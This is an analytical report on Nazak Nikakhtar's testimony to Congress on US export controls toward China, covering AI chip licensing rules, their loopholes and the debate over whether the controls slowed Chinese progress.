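# Nazak Nikakhtar's testimony on US export controls and China

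## Who Nikakhtar is, where she testified, and how export controls work

Nazak Nikakhtar, a trade lawyer who ran the US government's export control bureau for part of 2019, argues that the United States trades its technology to China for revenue. She believes the officials who wrote the US export rules meant to allow this.

Nikakhtar made her case most fully to a House subcommittee in May 2023. In *Reviewing the Bureau of Industry and Security, Part I*, Nikakhtar (2023) described a Chinese "tech-for-cash scheme" and wrote that the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) have gaps "intended to permit an enormous range of transactions" with China. The EAR determine when goods, software and technology need a government licence before they leave the country. They mainly cover "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses, and are administered by the Bureau of Industry and Security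 (BIS), part of the Commerce Department. Nikakhtar wanted stricter controls on exports to China, Russia, Cuba, North Korea and Iran, and more technology sharing with allies. She spent nearly all of the statement on China, since sanctions already keep American trade with most of the other countries small.

### Her career

Nikakhtar began as an analyst at BIS in the early 2000s. In 2004 she helped set up and lead Commerce's China/Non-Market Economy Office (a non-market economy is one where the state, rather than competition, sets many of the prices). She then audited foreign companies for the department for several years. This work was in trade enforcement rather than export licensing, and it influenced her proposals. In 2022 she proposed using a test from trade law to decide which Chinese companies the state controls.

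She returned to Commerce in 2018 as Assistant Secretary for Industry and Analysis. The Senate confirmed her on 19 March, according to FreightWaves' *Trump nominates BIS undersecretary*. Her office worked with business on trade and investment strategy but did not license exports. It also led the department's part in the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign investments for security risks.

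Early in 2019 she also took on the export control job. The Under Secretary for Industry and Security heads BIS, and the position had been vacant since April 2018. ExecutiveGov's *Nazak Nikakhtar steps down from role as acting undersecretary of industry security* dates her start to February, and FreightWaves dates it to early March. She says she was "performing the non-exclusive functions and duties" of the Under Secretary, which means she did the work the department could delegate without holding the office or the powers the law reserves for the officeholder. She did this while remaining Assistant Secretary, which is why the title "Under Secretary" carries an asterisk at the head of her Senate statement, *Threats to U.S. National Security* (2022).

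President Trump nominated her for the Under Secretary post itself in April 2019, and the Senate Banking Committee heard her on 5 June. Senator Sherrod Brown, the committee's senior Democrat, credited her with long experience in trade but said that she had "more limited experience in national security and export control matters" (Senate Banking Committee, *Nominations of Thomas Peter Feddo, Nazak Nikakhtar, Ian Paul Steff, Michelle Bowman*, 2019). She told the senators that "time is of the essence" in updating the export rules, as FreightWaves reported. On 29 August, after about six months at the top of the licensing system, she announced that she was giving up the Under Secretary's duties and returning to her other job. Neither she nor the department gave a reason, and she had not yet withdrawn from the confirmation process, according to Reuters' *Nominee to head U.S. export controls bureau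 gives up acting duties* (2019). A later biography, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Hon. Nazak Nikakhtar* (2024), mentions Senate confirmation only for the Assistant Secretary post, which she kept until 2021.

After leaving government, Nikakhtar joined Wiley Rein, a Washington law firm. In February 2024 she was a partner there and co-chair of its national security practice. Her statements from March 2021 onwards include a note that the views are hers alone, not those of the firm or its clients. Her practice covers export controls, sanctions and foreign investment reviews, so some of the firm's clients probably had a stake in the rules she was discussing, though the note does not identify any.

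### The hearings

Nikakhtar testified at least eight times between 2019 and 2024. Half of those appearances were before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to report on how trade with China affects US security.

| Date | Body | Subject | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 June 2019 | Senate Banking Committee | Her nomination as Under Secretary | Official and nominee |
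| 23 January 2020 | US-China Commission | Chinese companies' access to US capital | Official |
| 30 July 2020 | Senate Commerce subcommittee | Supply chains and reshoring | Official |
| 19 March 2021 | US-China Commission | US capital and China's military industry | Private lawyer |
| 14 April 2022 | US-China Commission | China's trade practices | Private lawyer |
| 11 May 2022 | Senate Intelligence Committee | Supply chains, technology and export controls | Private lawyer |
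| 11 May 2023 | House Foreign Affairs subcommittee | Export controls | Private lawyer |
| 1 February 2024 | US-China Commission | Risks of Chinese IT products in the US | Private lawyer |

Nikakhtar's first two Commission appearances were mainly about capital and only touched on export controls. Nikakhtar (2020), in *China's Quest for Capital*, described how Chinese companies raise money on American stock exchanges, and Nikakhtar (2021), in *U.S. Investment in China's Capital Markets and Military-Industrial Complex*, traced that money towards the Chinese armed forces. In 2020 she warned that American investors may unknowingly be funding companies on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that face special trade restrictions for reasons of security or foreign policy. Those restrictions limited a company's access to American goods such as chips but did not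 stop it from raising American money.

For her third appearance, which dealt with trade, she wrote *Challenging China's Trade Practices* (2022). At the fourth, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024), her panel discussed Chinese information technology already in the United States rather than US exports to China.

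Nikakhtar explained her thinking at length in her July 2020 statement, while she was still in office. The statement appears in the Senate Commerce Committee's *The China Challenge* (2023), the published record of the hearing. She told the senators that Beijing prefers tactics that international rules barely cover. She said it subsidises industries without fully reporting the subsidies to the World Trade Organization, steers capital to state-owned companies, and lets factories produce far more than the market can absorb, so that prices collapse and foreign rivals close. She gave the example of fibre-optic cable, the wiring behind 5G networks, whose world price fell in 2019 because of Chinese overproduction. She feared that semiconductors would be next.

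Nikakhtar said that American technology reaches China in two ways. Some is stolen, and she cited estimates that theft causes losses of $50 billion to $600 billion a year, a range too wide to support much of a conclusion. American companies also give up intellectual property voluntarily, "in exchange for short-term market access and profits". She added that America's most advanced industries earn a good part of their revenue in China, which gives the Chinese government leverage over the money that pays for their research. She thought policymakers neglected this.

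This is broadly the argument she made later, but the remedies were different. She asked for a permanent effort to identify products critical to national security, tax cuts and other incentives to invest at home, and government purchasing that would guarantee new factories some customers. She also wanted help for young industries to reach commercial scale, and trade agreements to raise American exports. She did not ask for tighter export licensing, perhaps only because she was speaking for the administration and was no longer responsible for BIS.

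By May 2022, when she testified before the Senate Intelligence Committee, heavier use of export controls had become one of her main recommendations, along with proposals on financial sanctions and on Chinese companies' ties to the state. The other witnesses, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence (2022), were the China analyst James Mulvenon and Dewey Murdick, director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The House hearing a year later was entirely about export controls. The other witnesses at that hearing were Kevin Wolf, who had overseen export licensing policy at Commerce under President Obama; Steve Coonen, a former Defense Department official who had worked on technology exports to China; and Giovanna Cinelli, an export control lawyer.

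### The 2018 law

BIS draws its authority from the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), which President Trump signed in August 2018. Before that, the underlying statute was largely defunct, and presidents kept the controls in force by issuing a new declaration every year. ECRA gave the controls a permanent basis and required the executive branch to identify and control "emerging and foundational" technologies that are essential to national security.

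That instruction has proved awkward to carry out. Eric Hirschhorn, who headed BIS under Obama, explained why at a July 2019 hearing, printed as the Senate Banking Committee's *Export Control Reform Implementation* (2020). He said it is often too early to control an emerging technology, because nobody can write a meaningful, precise rule until people apply the technology in fairly specific ways. A foundational technology is by definition already in widespread use, and foreign companies typically sell it too, so it may be too late to control it. ECRA also sets competing goals. Congress wanted agencies to consider whether a technology is available abroad and how a control would affect its development in the United States, and it preferred controls shared with allies to those the United States imposes alone.

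Senator Jon Tester complained at the same hearing that the administration had sent no one to answer questions, though he was only assuming that the committee had invited a government witness. Nikakhtar was performing the Under Secretary's duties that month.

Hirschhorn thought that the existing system worked well and that ECRA would improve it. Nikakhtar told the House subcommittee that ECRA was a foundation and that the system built on it needed "an overhaul". She wanted to undo the reforms of an earlier, similarly named programme, "Export Control Reform", which ran across the government from roughly 2009 to 2016 and which she said loosened the EAR in many places.

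### One chip sale, step by step

If an American company wants to sell AI chips to a data-centre operator in China, the chips may come from a factory in Taiwan, and US law does not automatically cover everything made abroad. Two rules extend its reach. Under the de minimis rule, a foreign-made product falls under US controls if controlled American content makes up more than a set share of its value, usually 25%. The foreign direct product rule covers certain items that a foreign factory makes with American technology, software or equipment, even if they contain no American parts. The second rule matters a great deal for chips because factories outside the United States depend on American design software and machinery.

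If the chip is subject to the EAR, the company has to classify it. BIS's Commerce Control List describes sensitive items by their technical specifications and gives each entry a classification number, such as 9A610 for military aircraft and related items. A powerful AI chip will match an entry, but a simple chip for a household appliance may not. Items that match no entry are classed as EAR99 and usually need no licence. Whether a listed item needs a licence also depends on its destination, so the same chip can need one for China but not for a close ally.

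The seller next checks the buyer. If the data-centre operator is on the Entity List, the seller will generally need a licence even for EAR99 goods. BIS also restricts sales to military end users. Nikakhtar trusts this step least because of what China calls military-civil fusion, a policy of making civilian companies and research serve the armed forces. If every Chinese company can be put to military use, knowing that a buyer is civilian gives little assurance about how the goods will be used.

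Export controls also depend on the end use. The EAR restrict exports for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, whoever the buyer is. End use is harder to determine for a data centre, because the operator owns the chips while customers elsewhere rent the computing power over the internet. BIS issued an interim final rule on this in November 2026. The rule restricts sales of AI chips to third-party data centres in countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and requires licences for five other countries, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. The new controls also cover some foreign data-centre activities involving remote access, according to Wiley's client alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

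After these checks, the sale either needs a licence, qualifies for an exception or needs no licence. Most American exports need none. Nikakhtar cited BIS figures showing that only about 0.7% of exports to China required a licence in 2022, and she took this as plain evidence of gaps in the controls. It is weaker evidence than she suggests, because the total covers everything America sells to China, including goods such as soybeans.

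The thousand AI chips in our example need a licence. Nikakhtar reminded the senators in 2022 that an export control sends a sale to review rather than banning it. Officials start from a licence review policy, which varies with the item, the destination and the buyer. Under a presumption of denial, they expect to refuse the licence unless the company persuades them otherwise. Under a presumption of approval, they need a reason to refuse it, and under case-by-case review they start with no presumption either way. A change of policy can therefore open or close a market without any change to the control list.

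BIS can approve an application, deny it or return it without action, for example because the form contains a mistake or the sale needs no licence. According to figures Nikakhtar gave the House, BIS handled 41,446 applications in 2021. It approved 86.0% of them, returned 12.3% and denied 1.7%. These totals cover the whole world, and the category with the most approvals was military aircraft and related items, with 5,265 licences, so readers can learn very little from them about chips for China.

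## Her argument for blocking technology transfer, and the objections

Officials who license American exports have traditionally followed a strategy known as "run faster", in which American companies sell advanced technology to China and spend the revenue on the next generation to stay ahead. Nikakhtar told the Senate Intelligence Committee in 2022 that this had failed, because Chinese customers skipped the years of trial and error that American companies had gone through. She wanted the government to "block" and "run faster" at the same time, by refusing licences for critical technology going to adversaries in China and putting more money into innovation at home. She supported the Chips Act, a plan to subsidise American chip factories, but wanted conditions to stop recipients from expanding in China with the money the subsidies saved them.

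Supporters of selling to China also argue that if Chinese companies cannot buy American products, they and their government will invest more in local rivals. Gregory Allen (2025) set out both arguments in *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* before rejecting them. He is a former Pentagon AI official now at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. When Nikakhtar answered industry's objections in 2023, she addressed lost revenue and companies moving abroad, but not this argument.

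The case for blocking technology transfer to China depends on whether a sale gives away more than it earns and whether companies can replace the lost sales elsewhere. It also depends on whether technology sold to civilian buyers stays in civilian use, and whether allied governments or American companies undermine the controls by acting on their own. Nikakhtar took a firm position on each of these points.

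### What a sale gives away

Her first example was ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. ASML spent 20 years and billions of dollars developing them, using some technology under US control. Nikakhtar said Chinese chipmakers could reverse engineer one in three years if they got hold of it. She cited sources for ASML's costs but not for the three-year estimate.

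The sale she described never happened. SMIC, China's most advanced maker of logic chips (the kind that do the computing), reportedly ordered an EUV machine in April 2018, but export controls blocked the sale, according to Allen. The example is a reason to keep blocking such sales, but it does not show that the "run faster" approach gave the technology away.

Her second example was hypersonic weapons, missiles that manoeuvre at more than five times the speed of sound. She said that one American company's chip technology had let the Chinese military get ahead of the United States. She called this well documented but did not name the company or cite a document. Even if she was right, a missile programme also needs engines, materials and test facilities, so it is hard to say how much of China's progress came from American chips.

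The obvious objection is that buying a product does not teach the buyer how to make it. Chinese companies bought Nvidia's chips for years, yet Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, still cannot match them. Its best chip for 2026 has half the computing performance of one that Nvidia began shipping in 2022, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI.

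Allen gives better evidence for Nikakhtar's claim than she did. The companies that sell chipmaking machines also train their customers to use them. Before October 2022 they could help advanced Chinese factories with planning, installation and repairs, and industry sources told Allen that some also did contract research on advanced production methods for Chinese clients. He describes something similar in electric cars, where Tesla's Shanghai factory came to buy more than 95% of its parts locally, and the Chinese suppliers that grew with it now serve its competitors. In both cases, Chinese companies learned through years of working with foreign ones. Her claim is therefore fairly strong for machinery that comes with service and training, but weaker for finished chips.

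### Whether companies can do without Chinese revenue

Nikakhtar told the senators that American companies could replace or even exceed their Chinese revenue by selling more at home and to allies. She put the cost of moving American supply chains out of China at about 1% of GDP in the short run, and less if allies did the same. She expected a gain after three to five years. She did not show how she reached these figures.

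A year later Nikakhtar added that China's industrial subsidies far exceed what any one American company could earn in China. This compares a whole country's subsidies with one company's sales. Her point could also support the other side, since a company whose rivals have state support needs all the revenue it can get. In the same statement she warned that losing the market for older chips would cut off the money for developing new ones, so she did not reject the idea that sales pay for research. She objected to depending on an adversary for the revenue.

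Some evidence suggests that the revenue can be replaced, at least for the most advanced products. ASML's chief financial officer told investors in July 2024 that the company forecasts worldwide demand for chips and that it makes no difference which country produces them. Allen concludes that the controls shifted demand more than they destroyed it. Advanced machines that would have gone to China went to Taiwan, South Korea, the United States, Japan and Europe, while China bought more machines for making older types of chips. Demand for AI chips has also been enormous. Five American companies alone were expected to spend more than $450 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026.

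Nvidia nevertheless lost a market it had dominated. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Associated Press that it had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls, according to *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026). During a boom, Nvidia can probably sell those chips to other customers. Companies whose products are in less demand may find this harder, and Nikakhtar said that American chip companies had built factories specifically to supply China. She conceded that new supply chains would take time, but thought national security justified the cost.

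### Civilian buyers, investors and the Chinese army

Nikakhtar made most of her case that civilian business with China also serves its army in two early appearances before the US-China Commission. In January 2020 she told the commissioners that China's top military body had formally adopted military-civil fusion, which she called civil-military integration, in December 2015, and that the policy also covered Chinese companies' operations abroad. She also cited Article 7 of the 2017 National Intelligence Law, which compels private companies to cooperate in "state intelligence work". Between 2013 and 2019, Chinese companies raised over $48 billion through 119 new listings in the United States.

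In March 2021 Nikakhtar gave much larger figures. At the end of 2020 Americans held shares and private stakes worth over $2.3 trillion in companies based in mainland China and Hong Kong. This included $221 billion in AI companies and $21 billion in semiconductor companies. Nearly $49 billion was in companies on the Entity List, and nearly $48 billion was in companies the Pentagon had linked to the Chinese military. She argued that much of this money was helping the military, because every company there has to serve the state.

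In the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Hearing on U.S. Investment in China’s Capital Markets and Military-Industrial Complex* (2021), Ryan LaFond, an investment manager on the same panel, pointed out that most share purchases send the company no money, because investors are buying from one another. LaFond managed investments in China, so he had an interest in the matter, but he was right on this point. The $2.3 trillion was the value of the holdings, and most of it did not pass from American investors to Chinese companies in the year she was describing. By her own figures, Chinese companies raised about $11.7 billion by going public in the United States in 2020. LaFond said restrictions might still make it more expensive for Chinese companies to raise capital, depending on whether investors elsewhere replaced the Americans.

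She made a similar mistake when she calculated that American holdings in the military-linked companies came to 27% of China's official defence budget. This compares the value of shares built up over many years with a single year's spending.

The extent of the Chinese state's control over companies is also uncertain. Tamar Groswald Ozery, a Harvard scholar of Chinese corporate law, told the same hearing that controlling companies through state ownership is less simple than people assume. The party can mobilise companies for its goals, she said, but doing so uses up money and political capital. LaFond raised the practical question of how much of a company's steel has to go into tanks, rather than buildings, before the company counts as a threat.

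In 2021 Nikakhtar argued that even trade in simple goods helps China's army, because it frees the country's resources for advanced industries. If so, trade in almost everything is a security risk, and her reasoning doesn't help officials decide what is worth controlling.

Her worry about diversion has some support. Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, cites a Reuters report that two Chinese universities close to the army bought servers from the American company Super Micro. However, both universities were already on the Entity List, so identifying them as a risk didn't require a theory about all Chinese companies.

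The government has since moved closer to her position on investment. Treasury rules in force since January 2025 ban some American investments in Chinese chip, quantum computing and AI companies and require investors to report others, with a broad exemption for publicly traded shares. Congress wrote the programme into law in December 2025.

### Huawei and the allies

Nikakhtar thought the United States should often act before its allies agreed to. She said that Europe does more business with China and that Japan and South Korea are more exposed to it geographically, so waiting for every ally to agree would delay controls or prevent them.

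Nikakhtar cited Huawei as evidence. In May 2019 the United States put the company on the Entity List for violating sanctions on Iran. American businesses protested that foreign competitors would take over their sales. Nikakhtar said that allies instead quietly cut back their own sales, without any legal obligation, because the American decision had given them "top cover". The result, she said, was the "crushing defeat" of Huawei's smartphone business.

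This leaves out that in 2020 the United States extended the foreign direct product rule to Huawei, which brought Huawei's foreign chipmakers under American licensing. The most important was Taiwan's TSMC, which made Huawei's most advanced chips. Allen reports that Huawei launched a TSMC-made AI chip in mid-2019 and was deploying it with customers later that year, after the listing. In his account, Huawei lost access to TSMC because of the 2020 change, and only temporarily. The article Nikakhtar cited for the collapse of the phone business dates from August 2021, so it can't be used to separate the effect of voluntary restraint from that of the rule.

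Nikakhtar knew about the rule. In 2023 she described the "broad Huawei FDPR" as roughly what she wanted for exports to all Chinese companies. Some allies may well have pulled back by choice, but she named none, and it is difficult to confirm a retreat that governments keep quiet. The case does show that the United States can act alone when foreign suppliers depend on its technology and it is willing to use that dependence against them.

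Emily Weinstein, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, was more cautious. In testimony the center published five months after Russia invaded Ukraine, she argued that export controls are more likely to work when allies adopt them together. She also warned that their success against Russia might not carry over to China, which is central to many global supply chains.

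Events since then mostly support her. Feith, who worked on technology policy at the National Security Council and favours tighter controls, told senators in June 2026 that Dutch and Japanese companies were still selling China large volumes of chipmaking equipment and undercutting American firms. American businesses had feared this in 2019. His clearest example of a successful control was the one on EUV machines, which the United States had coordinated with the Netherlands since 2019.

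Huawei has recovered, at least in AI chips. The Associated Press reported that it had overtaken Nvidia in China by June 2026. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, expected Huawei and Cambricon, a smaller Chinese company, to dominate China's AI server market. Huawei's next AI chip, the Ascend 960, is due to go on sale in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

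### Whether companies would leave

Industry has long warned that strict controls would drive American companies abroad. Nikakhtar called this warning outdated. She said no other country offers the same combination of transparent regulation, legal protection for inventions, economic stability and infrastructure. In her view, Asia faced threats from China and North Korea, Europe had an energy crisis, and South America lacked the skilled workers these companies would need.

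She was probably right that few companies would move their headquarters because of export controls, but they can keep their headquarters in the United States and ship to China from factories elsewhere. Feith lists exporting from offshore among the loopholes that American toolmakers use. The chip industry had already placed much of its production abroad for other reasons. Nikakhtar herself said the United States relied on Taiwan for 92% of its most advanced chips. She also passed on rumours that companies hoping for Chips Act money would use it to free up capital for China and Southeast Asia. She wanted rules that apply to American technology in other countries as well, which would deal with some of these problems.

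### How far ahead was China?

Nikakhtar often said that China had already caught up or taken the lead. Several of these claims were wrong or went well beyond her evidence.

In 2022 Nikakhtar told senators that China was "vastly ahead" in AI, but gave no source. A year earlier, she had counted 35 American AI start-ups worth more than $1 billion and 21 Chinese ones.

In 2023 she told the House subcommittee that China was ahead of the United States in both the capacity and the capability to make chips at 10 nanometres and below. These numbers name generations of manufacturing technology, and smaller ones are newer. She may have been comparing factories in China with factories in the United States, which would leave out the Taiwanese factories that make the best American-designed chips. Even so, the claim about capability is doubtful, since SMIC has been stuck at 7 nanometres for years, as Allen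 notes, and has no EUV machines.

In the same statement, she said that China surpassed the rest of the world in 37 of 44 key technologies, including AI. The figure comes from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's Critical Technology Tracker, which measures each country's share of the most highly cited research papers. This share is a useful sign of where a country may be strong in the future, but it does not measure who makes the best products or can manufacture them in quantity, and Nikakhtar did not explain the difference.

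In March 2021 she also called it "a certainty" that China would reach parity with the United States in semiconductors, perhaps in as little as four to five years. That time has passed. Somala and Bye estimate that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter of Nvidia's output, and that its best chip has about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300. By these estimates, Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. They expect it to remain about four years behind until 2030. In December 2025, Allen described the United States as still the overall leader in AI.

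Her policy does not depend on these claims, and in some ways it is easier to defend without them, because withholding American technology would have achieved much less if China really had been vastly ahead in AI.

### Do controls slow China down or speed it up?

Some of the best evidence that chip controls hurt China comes from its own executives. Allen quotes Liang Wenfeng, who runs the AI company DeepSeek, as saying in July 2024 that "Money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was the chip bans. Liang also said that Chinese companies needed two to four times as much computing power to get the same results. In May 2025 a vice-president at Tencent's cloud business called the shortage of chips and computing power the most severe problem. Executives may have reasons to exaggerate, but smuggling also suggests that the controls hurt. Feith cites an estimate that smuggled chips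 made up about a third of China's total computing power by the end of 2025, which also means that many chips got past the controls.

The controls also made China want to replace American technology. Allen dates the change to April 2018, when the United States acted against ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company. Chinese leaders treated it as a turning point in their speeches from that time. In 2019 the memory-chip maker YMTC began removing American technology from its supply chain, with more than 800 people at the company and its suppliers working on the project. YMTC was preparing for controls that might come, since no significant American controls applied to it yet.

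Allen does not think this greater determination necessarily sped up progress. China came to dominate solar panels and did very well in electric cars without any American export controls. A 2024 study by Bernstein, an investment research firm, found that China would probably beat its official targets in chip design and manufacturing but might miss them in equipment and materials. Allen thinks progress depended mainly on how difficult each technology was, and much less on whether the United States had restricted it. Feith makes the same argument more forcefully, and says that selling more to China would only subsidise its industry.

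The two men advocate export controls, and nobody can observe what China would have done without the controls. Still, their account fits what has happened to Huawei. The controls helped it win customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia, but also denied it the machines it needs to make better chips in large numbers. Huawei now leads the Chinese market, though its chips are well behind Nvidia's.

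Allowing chip sales to China again has not brought the old customers back. President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell China its H200, a powerful but older chip. By then Beijing was encouraging companies to buy Chinese chips, and as of April 2026 no H200s had arrived, according to Feith. He thinks some officials in Beijing may want to force Chinese AI companies to rely on Huawei, while others may be holding out for Nvidia's newer chips. In either case, the United States cannot return to "run faster" in AI chips just by approving the sales.

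## Which chips, tools and research she wanted controlled

Nikakhtar wanted licences for much more of what American companies and universities send to China, including technologies too new to appear on any control list. She told the US-China Commission in 2021, and the Senate Intelligence Committee in nearly the same words in 2022, that a foreign government can most easily acquire a technology while it is young, but that nobody knows all its uses then. She called AI a perfect example because the same advances can help businesses and serve dangerous purposes that nobody has yet foreseen.

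In 2021, Nikakhtar described two options for BIS. It could wait until a technology matured and then define it precisely, but the control would come late, might leave out something important, and would let developers "design out" of it with small changes. Or it could control a broad category immediately, which would also cover a good deal of harmless trade. She did not choose between them, but suggested that in either case BIS should require licences only for the riskiest countries and organisations. In 2022, in a passage about foreign investment, she favoured a broad definition applied to a few countries. The choice affected investment too, because reviews of foreign takeovers rely partly on ECRA's list of emerging technologies.

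Her answer avoids restricting trade with allies, but it doesn't solve the drafting problem Hirschhorn described in 2019. A rule covering "artificial intelligence" would have to specify whether translation apps and spam filters count, because anyone selling software to China would need to know.

By May 2023 BIS had identified only about 50 emerging and foundational technologies. Nikakhtar proposed letting companies, universities and other agencies nominate more, with BIS publishing its reasons for each decision. She also wanted a plain description beside every entry on the Commerce Control List, because only an engineer can tell what many of them cover. She objected to BIS's practice of leaving a technology uncontrolled when foreign companies also sell it, because those companies may be unwilling to sell to China or their products may be worse.

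A new technology is classified as EAR99 until BIS lists it, so most Chinese buyers can get it without a licence. Nikakhtar called it "absurd" that the most dangerous technologies faced the same requirements as tables and chairs. However, the official guidance she quoted tells exporters of EAR99 goods to check for embargoed countries, prohibited buyers and prohibited uses. For example, an unlisted AI technology would still need a licence if the buyer were on the Entity List. These checks depend on what the exporter can find out, so they are weakest against a buyer who hides who will use the technology.

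### How AI came under control

BIS set narrow technical thresholds for chips instead of adopting a broad definition of AI, and companies designed chips to fall below them, much as Nikakhtar had warned in 2021. In October 2022, BIS restricted Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia slowed the link between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second and offered the slower versions to China as the A800 and H800. DeepSeek used the H800 for its AI model, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

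In October 2023 BIS based the thresholds on total processing performance and performance density, which brought both chips under the controls. Nvidia then designed the H20. BIS required a licence for that chip too in 2025, then approved sales that summer. The thresholds still limited what Chinese buyers could get, since the H20 has fewer processing cores than the H100 it is based on.

The Bureau of Industry and Security tried to control AI models themselves in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added an export-control entry for model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which determine its answers. The entry covered only "closed-weight" models, whose developers keep these numbers private, and only those trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025)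 explained.

The same rule set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips. The United States and 18 partners were exempt, most other countries faced licences and limits on total computing power, and China, Russia and North Korea faced a presumption of denial. This was almost the reverse of Nikakhtar's formula because it applied narrow definitions to most of the world. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally withdrew most of it in November 2026, including the entry for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

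### Four gaps in the October 2022 rules

Besides covering Nvidia's chips, the October 2022 rules required licences for machines and technology used to make advanced chips in China, and restricted Americans from helping Chinese factories to make them. For logic chips, the controls on machines began at 14 to 16 nanometres. Seven months later, Nikakhtar told the House subcommittee that the rules had four gaps.

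She said that Chinese companies could avoid the licence requirements by reincorporating outside China. BIS dealt with this fairly quickly for AI chips. Since 17 November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send them to any company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A Chinese company therefore can't avoid the requirement by registering a subsidiary in Singapore. It might still do so by moving its real headquarters abroad, but that is much harder than changing where it is registered.

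The January 2025 rule had moved this older requirement to a different part of the EAR, so when BIS stopped enforcing the rule, some exporters wondered whether the requirement had lapsed too. On 31 May 2026 BIS said in guidance that it had not, as Greenberg Traurig's *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits* explains. By then some Chinese companies' subsidiaries in Southeast Asia may have bought Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips without licences. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, described officials arguing over whether their own policy had allowed this. The guidance let "bona fide" data-centre operators keep using the chips they had, but did not define the term, as Holland & Knight (2026) noted.

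Chinese companies could also rent chips they were not allowed to buy. BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not subject to the EAR, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Nikakhtar did not include this among her four gaps. The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 largely addresses it. Exporters now need a licence if they know AI chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another embargoed country. The requirement depends on where the customers are headquartered, although Johnson described it as a restriction on data centres inside embargoed countries.

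The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, or roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and operators must add up the computing power of linked data centres. Those already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk of diversion. American-headquartered companies that meet reporting requirements are exempt from this rule.

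The next gap Nikakhtar identified was diversion, in which goods made abroad with American technology could reach companies on the Entity List through Chinese companies that were not on it. According to the Congressional Research Service, Huawei used design firms as intermediaries to have TSMC make its Ascend AI chips. BIS now presumes that certain advanced logic chips are controlled AI chips unless the factory can show otherwise, and the November 2026 rule left fewer ways to do so. This makes Huawei's method harder to repeat, but diversion remains possible in other areas. Changxin Memory Technologies, a leading Chinese memory-chip maker, was still not on the Entity List in September 2025 and could buy American chipmaking machines. BIS also suspended its rule on the affiliates of listed companies until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025).

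She also objected that BIS controlled machines only when they were for leading-edge chips, although most of these machines can also make older chips with minor adjustments. Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, gave an example in *Export Control Loopholes* (Ball, 2025). Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, told a House subcommittee that ASML's immersion lithography machines, the generation before EUV, can make both 28-nanometre and 7-nanometre chips. The Dutch government allowed some sales to Chinese companies for legacy production, and the buyers then stockpiled the machines or moved them to advanced production lines.

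BIS partly closed this gap in December 2024, when it added controls on "node-agnostic" tools, which factories use for both legacy and advanced chips. American exports of chipmaking equipment to China fell from $6.8 billion in 2021 to $4.2 billion in 2024, not counting sales through other countries. The remaining problem is mostly the allied sales that Feith described. Ball's example was Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that could sell China tools that do the same job as restricted American ones. In *Protecting the Foundation* (2025), Chris McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, argued for a countrywide ban on selling China any machine capable of advanced production. He thought that controls on particular companies could not keep up with new Chinese factories and complicated ownership.

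The last gap Nikakhtar identified was that Americans could still work in Chinese plants making legacy chips. She thought their expertise would also help China make advanced ones. In September 2025, the Congressional Research Service still listed technology for older chips and training for Chinese staff as open to China, so this gap had probably not closed. Her reasoning is plausible, given what Allen found about toolmakers training their customers, but she offered no evidence of how much knowledge passes from legacy to advanced production.

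### Two forecasts

Nikakhtar predicted in 2023 that the October rules would not "materially slow" China's progress in advanced chips. McGuire told Congress in November 2025 that the controls on machines had slowed it, though not enough, which is consistent with SMIC remaining at 7 nanometres for so long. BIS had strengthened the rules twice by then, so the first version might have been as ineffective as Nikakhtar expected. She found real weaknesses in the rules but was too pessimistic about what the revised controls could achieve.

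She also expected China to flood the world with legacy chips, the kind of glut she had warned of in 2020, and said overproduction had already begun. China did buy more machines for making older chips, as Allen reported, but in late 2025 Ball and McGuire still treated Chinese dominance in legacy chips as a danger to prevent. In September 2025 Beijing opened an anti-dumping case against American analog chips, which are mostly made with older processes. The Congressional Research Service counts such cases as retaliation for export controls, so this one is poor evidence about prices, but it does show that American companies were still selling these chips in China.

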